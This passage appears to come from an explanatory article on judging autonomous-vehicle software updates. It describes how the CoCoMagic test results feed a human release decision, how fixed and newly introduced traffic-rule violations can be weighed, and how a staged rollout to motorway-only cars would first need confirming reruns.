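### Deciding about the release

Yousefizadeh and colleagues leave the decision about an update to human judgement and don't propose a score above which a team should block it. They intend CoCoMagic's results to be one of several pieces of evidence. Others could include collision counts, a search for faults in the updated version alone, and tests on scenes drawn at random from the driving the car will do.

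Suppose an update fixes 30 distinct violations in rain and introduces one, the intersection case. The team can't simply subtract one from 30, because the counts don't show how often each situation occurs or how much harm it could do. Driving past a person on a crosswalk could reasonably block the release by itself. That decision is easier to hold to if, before anyone has a deadline to meet, the team has agreed which kinds of failure will block any release.

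If the regression occurs only near pedestrians, the team may be able to release the update first to cars that drive only on motorways. A RuleFit rule linking the regression to pedestrians isn't enough to justify that. The team would first need to confirm the link with controlled reruns and test the updated version separately on motorways.
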